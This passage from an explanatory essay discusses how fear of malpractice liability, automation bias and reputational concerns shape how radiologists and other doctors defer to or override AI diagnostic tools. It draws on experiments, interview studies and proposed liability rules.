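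The researchers left out one radiologist who had realized the cover story was false. The table shows how the other five read the X-rays that the AI got wrong.

| | No AI | Results deleted | Results saved | Results saved, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed when the AI reported "normal" | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Needless follow-ups when the AI reported "abnormal" | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

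Most of the harm from the AI's errors occurred even when the radiologists thought nobody would keep its results. In that case, wrong "abnormal" results raised needless follow-ups by about 29 percentage points, and missed cancers rose by 24 points when the AI wrongly gave a "normal" result. Saving the results added another 5.5 points to needless follow-ups and about six to missed cancers, but the six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

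Baird, who also worked on this study, thinks the extra errors might reflect fear. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance*, he says it doesn't matter how often a radiologist has been right to disagree, because the one mistake is "now in the patient's file". The follow-up result fits the prediction that fear leads to extra tests. But with five radiologists and eight X-rays, 5.5 points is only about two readings out of 40. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them, so the experiment may well understate the effect of fear in a real hospital.

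Fear and automation bias need different remedies. A safe harbour for justified overrides might reassure a radiologist who is afraid to disagree, but it wouldn't help one who believes a wrong result. Changing what the AI shows her might help. When the AI drew boxes, the radiologists missed fewer cancers on X-rays it had called normal, perhaps because the boxes saved them effort on other X-rays. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

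Deleting the AI's results would reduce the fear of blame, but it would leave patients worse off if it also destroyed the evidence they need to bring a claim. Hospitals also need those results to find out whether the tool works.

### What clinicians report about being sued

Some clinicians worry about the legal risk of disagreeing with AI, but the worry doesn't seem universal. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study of 20 professionals, three were concerned about the legal implications of not following a recommendation, and two thought AI could help them legally by documenting the reasons for their decisions.

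Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatry study, were wary of the legal risk when their assessment differs from the AI's. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one doctor feared that a patient would sue over "not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". Another expected chatbots' answers to appear in legal action and encourage defensive medicine.

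Physicians can worry about a lawsuit without deferring to an AI. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review, found that most physicians would rely on their own or a colleague's judgement if they disagreed with an AI. They might act differently in practice, and very few of the studies it covered looked at malpractice or liability.

Parikh and Lexa cite a survey in which more than 52% of breast imaging specialists said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress. They also report that some radiologists who disagree with an AI's flag now explain why in their reports. This slows the radiologists down, and Parikh and Lexa consider it low-value work that breeds resentment. But it lets a radiologist protect herself without ordering a scan she thinks is unnecessary.

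The best evidence that fear of blame can fade comes from Glasgow, where NHS hospitals introduced software that flags chest X-rays for urgent review. For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff beforehand, eight of them radiologists, and 14 of them again at least five months after the software arrived. Liability was the main legal and ethical concern before the launch. Some radiologists were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it and came to think that liability would be no more of a problem than it already was. They pointed out that they could see a patient's history and earlier images, while the software analysed each X-ray in isolation.

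The radiologists also learned from experience that the software raised too many false alarms. One said that more than 90% of its flags were not significant, and estimated that checking them might reduce the number of X-rays read in a week from 1,500 to 1,400. People may find it much harder to override a tool that is nearly always right.

Even in Glasgow, the software sometimes changed what radiologists did. One described getting a second opinion on young people's X-rays that the software had flagged but the radiologist would otherwise have called normal. That may have been over-deference or a sensible precaution. Others worried that the software would sway less experienced colleagues too easily. The study was small and included only one of the staff who refused to use the software. Steel and colleagues relied on what radiologists said about their overrides and did not count them.

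### Why people may follow machines too little

Fear of looking incompetent can make people defer less. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (2007), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow ran experiments with students, patients in a clinic waiting room and medical students. All three groups rated a physician who used no aid as the best diagnostician. More recent research, described earlier, found that people think less of doctors who use AI, even for administration.

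People may care how others see them even when they have nothing to gain or lose by it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images over 50 rounds with AI recommendations. They were concerned about how someone they had just met would see their choices, and this distorted their decisions even though it made them do worse at the task. A doctor who wants to look capable without help has a similar reason to ignore good advice.

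Doctors face risks to their reputation and risks of liability at different times. A family doctor who consults a program in front of patients risks looking less able at every appointment, while lawsuits are rare and come only after harm. A radiologist seldom meets her patients, so she has less reason to worry about what they think of her using AI and more reason to worry about liability when the AI's flag is on file. The net effect probably differs between specialties, and a doctor could respond to both pressures by consulting AI as little as possible and following its advice whenever she does.

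Doctors can also underuse AI because they misjudge it. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier gave its predictions too little weight, although extra information about the patient did help them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist using AI.

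This and the experiments on automation bias can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Those experiments test people on cases where the machine is wrong, so any influence it has does harm. Radiologists could give a machine too little weight across all their cases and still repeat some of its mistakes.

### Whether more deference would be harmful

If most overrides make things worse, fear of blame could help patients by discouraging overrides. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* cites research on a setting where nearly every judge would have made better decisions by always following an algorithm. It also cites research on hiring in which managers often overruled an algorithm because of personal biases, not because they had information the algorithm lacked.

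Suppose the radiologist with a threshold of 59% thinks the machine has a 55% chance of being wrong in each of 100 cases, and that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. She would override it if she thought only of her patients, but she follows it because she fears being sued.

| True chance that the machine is wrong | Mistakes if she overrides | Mistakes if she follows |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, as she thinks | 45 | 55 |
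| 40%, because she underrates it | 60 | 40 |

Fear causes 10 extra mistakes if her estimate is right, but prevents 20 if she underrates the machine as much as in the second row. The numbers are invented, but the evidence from Agarwal and colleagues makes the second row realistic for some radiologists.

But fear of blame is a crude way to correct overconfidence. It affects a radiologist who judges the machine accurately as much as one who underrates it, and it may have the least effect on the very overconfident, who don't expect to be wrong. It also discourages overrides that are right but hard to explain to a jury. Showing radiologists how often their past overrides were correct would address overconfidence directly, if the hospital followed up on enough of them.

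Froomkin and colleagues would still object that deference that is right for today's patients can harm later ones, because doctors who never disagree with the machine produce no evidence of its mistakes. They considered a rule that would make an override malpractice only if it was grossly negligent, but thought doctors would then override too often, harming patients the machine had diagnosed correctly. They preferred to define the standard of care as a machine plus meaningful review by a doctor, with courts judging the doctor's overrides in the ordinary way. They admit that this would be expensive and might leave some patients unable to afford care.

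Neither rule guarantees much useful data. Froomkin and colleagues note that only correct overrides help train later machines, and these will become rarer as the machines improve.

Hospitals could get independent judgements without worsening anyone's care. For example, radiologists could read a random sample of scans before seeing the AI's results, and the hospital could then investigate every disagreement. This would keep the radiologists in practice and help the hospital learn about both their mistakes and the AI's. Froomkin and colleagues discuss a larger version, in which a tax on machine diagnosis would pay for a corps of expert radiologists to check the systems and create new training data. They warn that it would be hard to decide how big the corps should be, because there would be few market signals.
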